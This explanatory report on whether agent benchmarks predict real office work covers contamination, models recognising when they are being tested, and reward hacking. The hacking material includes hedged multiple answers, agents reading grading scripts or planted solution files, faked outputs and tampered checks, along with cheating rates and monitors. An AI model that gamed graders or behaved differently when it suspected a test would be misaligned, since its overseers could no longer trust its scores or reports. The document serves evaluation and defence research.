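| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Experts compare the result with the freelancer's | A model judge checks about 50 criteria, and all must pass |
| High score | 74%, including ties (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 24.7% in healthcare, 23.9% in finance (September 2026) |

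The GDPval figures for request length, files and time cover its 220 public tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced, achieved the 74% on GDPval. Anthropic reported the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved both DAYJOB scores.

One DAYJOB task shows how much a short request can leave out. A colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's fund reports from going out that day. The folder holds 13 files, including screenshots of share prices. One price is in South African cents, but someone entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two much smaller pricing problems and recommended delaying the reports, but it missed this error and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay.

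The Kenvue request is closer to GDPval's style because it specifies the ratio, both sources and the number of decimal places. A DAYJOB version might read, "Can you check the Kenvue page before it goes to the client?" The agent would have to notice that the page used basic instead of diluted earnings.

The form of the test greatly affects the score. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% on APEX-Agents but 19.8% on DAYJOB's finance tasks and 9.6% on its healthcare tasks. DAYJOB's longer rubrics alone could explain a drop this large. An agent that independently met each criterion 91% of the time would pass 69% of tasks with four criteria, the average in the original APEX-Agents, but fewer than 1% of tasks with 57.

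Scores would be much higher under less strict scoring. If a deliverable could pass by meeting 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. But the criteria are unweighted, so a deliverable could pass at 90% and still contain a mistake that makes it useless. In the fund task, for example, an agent might find the $26 million error but advise sending the reports once someone had confirmed the currency, without waiting for a correction.

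Some of the failures may also be judging errors, because even rare errors add up over about 50 criteria. Finley and colleagues don't give an error rate for their judge, Claude Opus 4.8. It comes from the same company as the top-scoring model and could favour that model. Attempts that time out don't count, which could inflate slow agents' scores.

### Do the scores predict real work?

The best argument that gains carry beyond the environment is that agents improved on real projects as well as simulated ones. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 4% in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. APEX-Agents scores also rose steeply in 2026. Early tests on the index's freelance projects gave agents only an hour and little useful software, so better conditions could account for part of the rise. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only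 about 4% after the organisers had extended the time and added software, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models and their agent harnesses.

Different tests also tend to favour the same models. Among the 23 models and settings that passed anything in DAYJOB, the healthcare and finance rankings had a correlation of 0.82. The two halves share a builder, a judge and an agent harness, which weakens this evidence. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to go along with real usefulness, though mainly for separate tasks that a person hands over, as programmers already do with coding agents.

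The first argument against relying on the scores is that the tasks leave out parts of professional work. None of the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham examined lets the agent ask a question, show a draft or receive feedback, or requires it to consider company strategy or other projects. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but someone created these to imitate a messy folder.

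Tasks seem to be easier when the request supplies the context. Finley and colleagues recount that GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI's researchers removed the instructions about where to find data and how to approach the problem. Many of the DAYJOB failures they describe come from accepting a wrong premise. In one task, a clinician asks the model to check a patient's blood tests before the patient is discharged with a diagnosis of Bell's palsy, a usually harmless facial weakness. The patient's neck pain and slurred speech suggest a possible torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a blood vessel as a possible cause, then decided that it shouldn't question the diagnosis and approved the discharge. A test that states the problem correctly in the request can't detect whether a model will accept a wrong premise.

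The lack of interaction could also make benchmarks too hard. An analyst who was unsure about the currency of a share price would ask a colleague, which DAYJOB does not allow. Companies often keep people closely involved when they use agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners cited by Mehta and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. A low score for unaided work may therefore understate how useful an agent is to someone who supervises it.

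Model rankings can also change from one kind of work to another. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance multimedia projects. In DAYJOB they were close in finance (23.9% and 21.5%), but in healthcare Opus passed more than twice as many attempts (24.7% and 11.6%).

The value of a score also depends on how easily someone can check the work. Each attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a DAYJOB finance task costs about $11.50 in computing, or roughly $48 per passing deliverable. That is much cheaper than 17 hours of a professional's time, provided someone can quickly pick out the one deliverable in four that is right. Checking the fund task would mean comparing every price with its source, which is most of the original job. Brand and Burnham expect checking to take up a growing share of professionals' time as agents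 do more of the work.

Simulated work is therefore a reasonable guide to which agents are worth trying on clearly specified tasks of the same kind, but a poor guide to what share of a job an agent could take over. None of these benchmarks includes a comparison of its scores with agents' results in actual jobs. A company could make that comparison by giving agents a random sample of past requests, with the files as they stood at the time, and having its staff grade the work without knowing which agent produced it. If the agents ranked in the same order as on a public benchmark, the company would have some reason to trust that benchmark when the next model appears.

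## When training and test material overlap

A benchmark is a poor guide to how well a model will do a company's own work if the developer trained the model on something close to the benchmark. The extreme case is contamination, where test tasks or close copies get into the training material. Milder overlap is more common and often deliberate, since practising similar work is the normal way to learn a skill.

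### Five kinds of overlap

| Shared by training and test | A higher score can show | It cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks themselves | The training worked | The model can do anything it hasn't practised |
| The world, with new tasks | The model can answer new questions about familiar files | It could cope with an unfamiliar project |
| The maker or generator, with new worlds | The skill carries over to new files | It carries over to work that other people would set |
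| The grader and rubric style | The output meets that grader's standards | Another reader would find the work better |
| The agent harness | The model works well with those tools | It would do as well with different ones |

If a model trained on the Kenvue task later answers 36.40, it may have learned to look up diluted earnings, or only that the answer to this question is 36.40. A new task in the same world might ask what share price would give a ratio of 30. The model has never seen the answer ($22.50), but it may remember that diluted earnings are $0.75 a share. In a new world by the same maker, remembered figures don't help, but familiarity with the maker's habits still can, for instance if the deciding number is usually in a workbook and the rubric usually requires two decimal places.

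A test can share its grader and harness with training even when every task and world is new. A model trained with a judge that rewards naming source files will name them everywhere and gain points wherever rubrics ask for sources, even if its analysis is no better. Having people regrade some outputs without the rubric would reveal this. Mercor warns that changing the harness, even to a different revision of its own agent software, may make results non-comparable with its leaderboard.

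A random split of the tasks, like Corecraft's, tests only new tasks in a familiar world. To find out whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar projects, a developer has to hold out whole worlds. This makes the score less precise because results within a world tend to be correlated, so it is better to hold out many small worlds than a few large ones. If the correlation within a world is 0.1, 240 test tasks from 31 worlds give about as much precision as 140 independent tasks, while 240 tasks from 8 worlds give only about as much as 60.

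### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model in one world and measures the gain on four sets of tasks.

| Test set | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The trained tasks | 30 |
| New tasks in the same world | 12 |
| Tasks in a new world by the same maker | 9 |
| Another maker's test | 6 |

The drop from 30 to 12 suggests that much of the first gain is specific to the trained tasks, for example because the model remembered answers. But developers pick training tasks that the model sometimes solves, which leaves room for improvement, while a test set may include tasks that the model always or never solves. The trained tasks could therefore show a larger gain without any memorising. Developers can rule out this explanation by filtering all the tasks by difficulty before splitting them at random into training and test sets.

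The drop from 12 to 9 could reflect familiarity with the first world's files, or the new world could be harder to improve in. The developer can check by training a second copy of the model in the new world and testing both copies in both worlds. If familiarity matters, each copy will gain more than the other in the world it was trained in.

The last drop, from 9 to 6, might come from the first maker's rubric style or tools, from a different mix of work, or from a different starting score. A rise from 25% to 37% is 12 points and removes 16% of the failures, while a rise from 80% to 86% is only 6 points but removes 30%.

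Both smaller drops could also be due to chance. If each set has 240 tasks, and gains vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 40 points, each average gain is uncertain by about 5 points and the difference between two averages by about 7. The 18-point drop is well outside that 7-point margin. Measuring a 3-point difference to within 3 points would take around 1,400 tasks per set.

The 6-point gain is the best evidence of general skill if the other maker's test did not leak into training and runs in a different harness. The four sets differ in too many ways to treat their gains as parts of one total, so the result does not show that a fifth of what the model learned is general.

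### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured directly how much a model gains from seeing the test. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", on the test questions. Both then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

OPG = (P_oracle − P_train)/P_oracle,

where P is the pass@1 score on the test questions. The table gives results in percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. The last column repeats the comparison with imitation in place of reinforcement learning.

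| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG | OPG with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.1 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5 | 32.0 |

With reinforcement learning, training on the test questions gave almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that the split between training and test questions is a weak test, because in their view the two sets are so similar that a model gains nothing from having seen the test questions.

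The other reading is that GRPO causes little memorisation. It reinforces the model's own successful attempts but never shows it the answers, and Chen and colleagues went through the questions only five times. The large gaps under imitation seem to support this reading, since they suggest that the test questions contained something to memorise. But imitation often harmed these models. On MATH, the copy that imitated answers to the test questions scored 64.2%, below the untrained model, so the last column is an unreliable basis for comparison.

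Both readings may be partly right. Training on a tenth of the MATH training questions raised the score to 73.6%, almost as high as training on the full set did. This suggests that training mostly brought out skills the model already had, so neither set of questions could add much.

Another of their experiments better supports the view that splitting a single source into training and test sets makes a weak test. They trained the model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested it on five groups of problems at increasing distance from them. The change in its score fell steadily, from a gain of 7.25 points on the nearest group to a loss of 2.5 points on the farthest. Each group had 80 problems, so that loss amounts to only two problems, but the decline across the groups is more convincing.

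The benchmarks cover mathematics and medical exams, with further checks on reading and logic questions. All the questions have short answers, and none involves an agent in a workplace. An agent environment gives a model much more to memorize, including a folder's layout, a company's policies and the figures in its accounts. The result is therefore no reason to think that training on an agent benchmark's test tasks would be harmless.

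Leaked text, by contrast, contains the answers. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the general training of four small models on 25 billion tokens of text. For one version of each model, they added five copies of the test questions and answers from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The contaminated versions' scores jumped at first, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the end of this training.

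The contaminated versions' lead returned after the researchers trained both versions on clean questions, by imitation or GRPO. The lead was more than 2 points in nearly every case and up to 4. A developer who checks for contamination only before this last stage could therefore miss it.

After imitation, the lead appeared only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, a smaller lead also appeared on two related tests, GSM-Plus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim think this suggests that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into general skill. The GSM-Plus result is weaker evidence for this than the HumanEval result, because GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K questions, and remembering the originals could help a model answer them. The largest model had only 4 billion weights, so the size of these effects in leading models is unknown.

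### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when experts chose 500 bug-fixing tasks from 1,699 candidates. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination.

At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the request never mentioned. In one case, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair fails if it gives the function any other name. Other tests checked for features that the request left out.

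About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But some models could pass faulty tasks because they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the request did not mention, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

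OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from its ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

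OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Tessl, a software company, Scale AI's researchers built the benchmark from 1,865 longer tasks, drawn from public, held-out and commercial code to resist contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

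Models seem to have passed some tasks they should have failed. OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken. In about 4% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests were too easy to pass. The faults in the other 23% should mostly cause sound solutions to fail, which would limit scores to about 77%, but the best model scored higher. It may have guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original code, or the reviewers may have been too strict. OpenAI's earlier contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

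Outside evaluators still run the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark and notes a major upgrade to the agent harness in February 2026, so part of any rise in scores at that point may come from the harness.

### Keeping a test out of training

Mercor has published APEX-Agents 1.1 in full, including the reference solutions and graders. Its terms allow evaluation only, forbid training and scraping, and require users to share their contact details before downloading. But the dataset also carries a CC BY 4.0 licence, which normally lets people reuse material for any purpose if they give credit. Clearer terms would make deliberate training a breach of contract, but they would do little about accidental leaks. A web crawler can collect a copy that someone posts elsewhere, and outsiders rarely see a laboratory's training data.

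Marker strings, often called canary strings, help prevent developers from accidentally training on test material. The test's publisher puts an unusual sequence of characters in every file, and developers discard any training document that contains it. This works only if developers filter strictly and every copy keeps the string. For example, a blog post that discusses the answer to the Kenvue task would probably not include the string.

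An agent can also find leaked answers during the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, a web-search test, have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and software discussions. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Encrypting published answers evidently doesn't protect them from an agent that can find the file and run code. Blocking internet access solves the problem for office tasks, but a web-search test requires that access.

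Private tasks give better protection, and OpenAI now recommends tests that experts write from scratch and keep private. Their main drawback is that outsiders can't inspect them for faults, and it took large audits to find the faults in both SWE-bench versions. The tasks also aren't fully private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because each test run sends the requests and files there. The benchmark operator then depends on the developer's promise not to keep them.

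A useful compromise is to publish some tasks and keep a similar set private. If one model does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, and its competitors don't, contamination is a likely cause. The tasks have to be split at random between the two sets, or a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for contamination.

Replacing the test tasks makes leaks of the old ones useless, but new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones, as happened with the move to APEX-Agents 1.1. Replacing them also doesn't reduce overlap in style if the same people write the new tasks.

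### Building for a test and choosing by its score

Some suppliers build training environments for particular tests. On its *RL Environments* page, Scale AI offers 370 tasks "Built for OSWorld 1.0", a test of operating a desktop computer. It describes them as OSWorld-style and weighted towards the hardest levels. It labels another 1,000 tasks "Built for OSWorld 2.0 + Agent Last Exam". Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

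None of this requires copying a test task. A model that trains on such a set may really become better at using a desktop. But a higher OSWorld score afterwards no longer represents computer use in general, because the developer has prepared the model specifically for that test. A test by another maker, with other applications, would be more informative. Scale comes closer to this in its own advertising, where it reports that training in its office environments raised a Qwen model's score by 13 points on Toolathlon and 3 on AutomationBench, both made by others. However, it gives no starting scores or margins of error.

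A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on anything like it, by repeatedly choosing the version that scores highest. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 3.7 points above its true ability. If the developer publishes that score, the part due to luck won't recur on new tasks.

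In one of their own experiments, Chen and colleagues trained models on problems of different difficulty, kept the version of each model that scored highest on a balanced test set, and reported results on the same set. Their larger model scored 81.5% after training on the hardest problems and 79.0% after training on the easiest. The set seems to have had 200 problems, so the difference is about five problems, and choosing versions by their scores on that set makes it harder to interpret. The usual remedy is to choose a version using one set of tasks and score it once on another. Developers could also disclose how many versions they tested, so that readers could estimate the effect of the selection.

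### Companies that sell training and publish rankings

Mercor sells training tasks to AI laboratories and ranks the same laboratories' models on APEX-Agents. Sequoia Capital's interview describes Mercor as "the primary agentic data vendor to the leading labs" and as bringing experts together to build both tests and training environments. Surge AI makes Corecraft for training and DAYJOB for testing. Scale AI helped create the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Pro. Kourabi and Patel report that Scale serves the laboratories less than it used to but still produces evaluations and keeps some data contracts.

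This arrangement can distort rankings even if everyone is honest. A laboratory that buys thousands of tasks from Mercor trains its model on Mercor's idea of a good task and rubric. That model may then outscore an equally capable competing model on Mercor's benchmark. Mercor also decides when to revise the test and which faults to fix. It benefits commercially when a hard benchmark exposes a weakness that its training tasks address.

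The reasons for one company to both sell training environments and run tests are largely practical. Bankers and lawyers who can write a sound rubric are scarce, and a company that has watched models fail knows what to test. The company also has a reputation to protect, since laboratories would have little use for a ranking they knew was rigged. If it publishes its tasks and software, others can check the results. Artificial Analysis checked the APEX-Agents results this way and got a similar score.

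That check is good evidence against false reporting, but not against an advantage for customers, because a model that has practised on Mercor's style of task will do well no matter who runs the test. Customer contracts are mostly private, so readers can't tell which of the ranked models had this practice. Mercor could disclose which developers bought training tasks in the same professions, and whether those tasks share authors or worlds with the test, without revealing prices or the tasks. Until then, a buyer has more reason to trust a lead that also appears on a test from a company that does not supply the leading model's developer.

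### Models that recognise a test

Simulated workplaces share features that real offices lack, such as invented company names, a fixed date and a tool for submitting the final answer. The model earns rewards in training while these features are present, and it may learn to behave differently without them. If the benchmark has the same features, its score measures only how the model behaves when they are present.

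According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a 2025 study found that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use at well above chance. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching American models.

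Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of test recognition in six open models. In each model's best layer, the signal rated a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real request over 70% of the time. Some of this may reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chats. At least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of suspecting a test, so reading an agent's reasoning is a poor way to check whether it recognizes one.

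For two of the models, the researchers could examine several stages of training. The signal was already present after general training on text, grew stronger after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed about the same. Recognizing a test therefore doesn't depend on reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces, though such training could still teach a model how to act when it detects a likely test.

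Anthropic tried to make Claude Opus 4.5 less likely to recognize tests by leaving out training environments that resembled its tests of misconduct, which give a model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. An early version was less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but by the end of training the rate had risen to about the same level. Anthropic suspects that other training, which taught the model to think about the motives behind a request, led it to consider testing as a motive.

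Recognizing a test matters most when it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Opus 4.5, misconduct rose only slightly in a few settings, and suppressing random signals sometimes had a similar effect. Scores on biology questions did not change significantly. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

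Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when told at the start of the request that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

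Anthropic's own figures for the related Claude Mythos 5.2 point in the same direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes them from the model's safety report. A judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of test conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the report gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

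The biology result suggests that recognition has little effect on whether an agent doing professional work can find the right ratio. Recognition could have more effect on whether the agent admits that it couldn't open the accounts. A benchmark of office tasks may therefore measure skill fairly well but overstate honesty.

Better environments remove some of the clues that tell an agent it is being tested. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes began to suspect a test when it was stuck and thought the environment was broken, for example when a database it had to use was empty. Checking that every task can be done therefore also makes a test harder to recognise. An evaluator can measure the effect of any remaining suspicion by running the same tasks with and without a sentence that says they are a test. If the results differ, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it believes it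 is being tested, and its test results are a less reliable guide to what it will do in an office.

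## Scoring well without doing the work, and repairing the grader

A model can raise its score without recognising or remembering a test by exploiting something the grader fails to check. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its purpose. Unlike ordinary judging errors, which are accidental and may help or hurt an agent, the errors in reward hacking result from the agent's own behaviour and raise its score. Training can make that behaviour more common even if the agent intends no deception, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward.

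### How a score can rise while the work gets worse

Suppose a developer trains a model on office tasks and measures its progress on held-out tasks with the same judge. The figures below are invented.

| Share of all attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work and passes | 30% | 28% |
| Doesn't do the work but passes | 5% | 30% |
| Score | 35% | 58% |

The developer sees a gain of 23 points, although the model now does slightly less of the work correctly. GRPO gives a false pass the same advantage as a true one, so the model learns from both. Holding tasks out of training rules out memorised answers but doesn't help here, because the judge accepts the same kinds of bad answers on new tasks.

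A judge's error rate applies only to answers like those used to measure it, so checking the judge's accuracy before training would not have revealed the problem. Before training, the judge passed 5 of 70 attempts that should have failed (7%). After training, it passed 30 of 72 (42%), because the model had learned to write the kind of bad answer that the judge accepts.

People could find the problem by reading a few passing deliverables. Of 20 chosen at random, about 3 would be false passes before training and about 10 afterwards. A second model judge using the same rubric might miss the problem.

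### Hedged answers in APEX-Agents

In early July 2026, Mercor discovered that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers where the task called for one. Bennett and colleagues call this *scattergunning*. It worked because the criteria required only that the right information appear in the output. In the Kenvue task, an agent could reply that the ratio is "36.40 or 35.92, depending on the earnings figure", and the judge would mark the criterion as met because the right ratio is there. Giving both ratios therefore always passes, whereas picking one at random would pass half the time.

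Giving two answers is sometimes reasonable, since a request can leave a real choice open. But Bennett and colleagues point out that professionals usually commit to one. A banker choosing between a median and a mean picks one rather than submitting a separate version of the financial model for each. Mercor removed or withheld the leaderboard scores of AI models that hedged by giving two answers.

Mercor (2026) had considered this possibility in February. It reported that Applied Compute: Small, a model trained on Mercor's expert tasks, wrote final answers averaging 1,956 tokens, compared with 631 for GLM-4.7. Mercor called this a moderate increase and took it to suggest that the model was not simply giving many answers in the hope that one was right. It also noted that GLM-4.7 often replied only that it couldn't find the right files. Length is weak evidence either way, because adding a second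 answer such as "or 35.92" takes only a few tokens.

Version 1.1 of the benchmark changed the tasks, the instructions and the judge. Experts audited its 240 tasks three times, twice to make sure that each had a single well-specified answer and once to check that the clues added to the project files were fair. The standing instructions now include a definition of scattergunning and a warning that it earns zero. The new judge gives zero for a criterion if the answer hedges on it, but still gives credit for the other criteria.

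Mercor's researchers built the judge by labelling 1,407 criteria from 337 attempts by hand and using software to refine a DeepSeek model's instructions. They held back 354 of those criteria to test it. The new judge detected far more hedging than an ordinary judge, but the rate of false fails rose from 5.3% to 8.0%. Bennett and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because the new judge was also more accurate than the average of three human graders.

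If the errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass 80% of the time at the old rate and 72% at the new one. The best score was 68.6% in September, when Mercor released this version, but it had risen to 84.2% by late November. That is well above 72%, so the errors probably cluster in a few tasks, unless the leading model's answers get fewer false fails than Mercor's sample did. Mercor may have labelled an unusually large share of borderline answers, since it was studying hedging. The size of the increase in the false-fail rate is also uncertain, because 2.7% of 354 criteria is fewer than ten verdicts.

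The errors are hard to eliminate because a hedge can look much like a helpful note. An agent that answers 36.40 and mentions that basic earnings would give 35.92 has committed to an answer, but the judge might still give it zero. Agents that learn to avoid the penalty may leave out such notes even when the reader would want them.

Some older models lost more than 20% on pass@1 under the new judge despite the warning, while newer leading models mostly lost nothing. Clearer tasks may partly explain this, because an agent has less reason to hedge when the files give a clear answer.

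### Audits of terminal tasks

Test scripts can be as easy to game as rubrics. The largest audits cover terminal tasks, in which an agent works at a command line, for example to configure a server, and a script checks the result. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), Bercovich, Segal and colleagues took tasks from five public benchmarks and told three leading models to find ways to pass without doing the work. The models couldn't see the grading scripts. After more than 40,000 attempts and a more thorough second round on 395 suspect tasks, the researchers confirmed that 331 were open to reward hacking.

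*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), two later papers by overlapping teams, give other totals. But all three papers report 3,632 successful hacks.

| Paper | Tasks open to hacking | Tasks audited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 | 1,860 | 18% |
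| Zhong and colleagues | 323 | 1,968 | 16% |
| Zeng, Zhong and colleagues | 409 | 1,860 | 22% |

The numbers of tasks audited differ because some benchmarks share tasks, and the total of 1,968 includes 108 of them twice. The 323 hackable tasks exclude duplicates and make up 17% of the 1,860 distinct tasks.

The rise from 323 to 409 hackable tasks is harder to explain. One of the five benchmarks, SETA, has 238 in both papers, while the total for the Terminal-Bench family doubled from 85 to 171. Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone went from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The later paper doesn't give a reason. It may count every task with at least one hack that a model judge confirmed, but that looser rule should have raised the SETA total as well. The papers therefore support only a range of 17% to 22% for the share of tasks that are hackable.

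The share of hackable tasks also depends on which model attacks them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) attacked 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the official one. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. An audit that uses an older model can therefore underestimate how hackable a grader is.

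Audits can also overcount exploits. When Rajan told Sonnet 5.5 to cheat and withheld the official repair, 31% of the model's supposed exploits were the same as that repair, so in those cases it had fixed the bug instead of cheating.

### Kinds of flaw

Some graders check too little. In 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks that Bercovich and colleagues collected, the agent's solution passed every test but contained no real logic. In 1,071, the agent made up the expected output without computing it. A hack can fall into more than one category. Similarly, in office work, an agent could type 36.40 into a cell where the banker wanted a formula, and it would pass if the grader checks only the number.

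Other graders rely on something the agent can read or change. Agents read the grading script or the answers in 529 hacks, replaced software that the check depended on in 428, and interfered with a measurement, such as a timer, in 236. These flaws need a different repair, because a more demanding test doesn't help if the agent can alter the program that runs it.

A single task often has several flaws. One SETA task requires a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Agents found three separate ways to fake the display, so fixing one flaw would have left the other two.

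A second model can catch many hacks by reading the record of an attempt. Bercovich and colleagues set their monitor so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. At that setting, it caught 82% of hacks when the record included the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it contained just the actions and their results.

### How often agents cheat without being told to

The audits show how many tasks an agent could cheat on if asked to. How often agents cheat without being asked varies widely with the model and the setting.

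*SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes 1,300 attempts at 20 long software projects by agents that had not been told to cheat. A model judge found that agents took some step towards a shortcut in 13.8% of attempts and submitted work containing a finished shortcut in 10.2%. GPT-5.5 submitted finished shortcuts in 26.0% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 finished shortcuts, so none earned a reward. Both counts would miss shortcuts that left no trace.

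Some wrong answers earn rewards. Rajan examined 873 attempts from a set used to train an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests with a repair that differed from the official one. When Rajan ran the two repairs side by side, 19.4% of the attempts gave a different result on a case that the bug report described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong repairs and most of the other differences to be harmless. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%. Some of these wrong repairs check for the exact case in the test and others look like ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, but both kinds teach the model something wrong.

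These counts all depend on someone's judgement of what an agent did. An environment with planted flaws avoids this, because its designer knows what to watch for. Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted hidden answer files and programming bugs in text games such as Wordle. Each flaw has a detector h(o, a), which equals 1 if action a, taken after the agent has seen o, exploits the flaw, and 0 otherwise. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. In a series of Wordle games, a model that had opened the answer file once almost always did so again.

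In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 terminal tasks. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and used software to record any access to those files. Each model attempted the tasks with no warning and with each of four increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent used the files.

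| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

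The vaguest warning is the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a specific leak would remove it instead of warning about it. This warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but failed with Gemini. A general warning may have even less effect in other environments. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Agents took them more than half the time, and an instruction to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalise lowered the rate by only 6 points.

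The rates may be too low because the software detects only planted shortcuts. They may also be too high, because some of the agents counted broke no explicit rule. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them, and some agents received no other warning. In one case, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. The software counts this the same as copying the solution without disclosing it.

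A model's cheating rate in one environment is also a poor predictor of its rate in another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of the five models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, but none cheated on more than 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often of the four but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

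### The hacker–fixer loop

Since warnings are unreliable, the grader itself has to reject shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues automate the repair with three models.

1. The *hacker* gets up to three tries to pass without doing the task. It can read the grading script, which helps a fairly weak model find flaws that a stronger one might otherwise find first.
2. The *fixer* studies the successful attack and edits the grader to block it.
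3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the software undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

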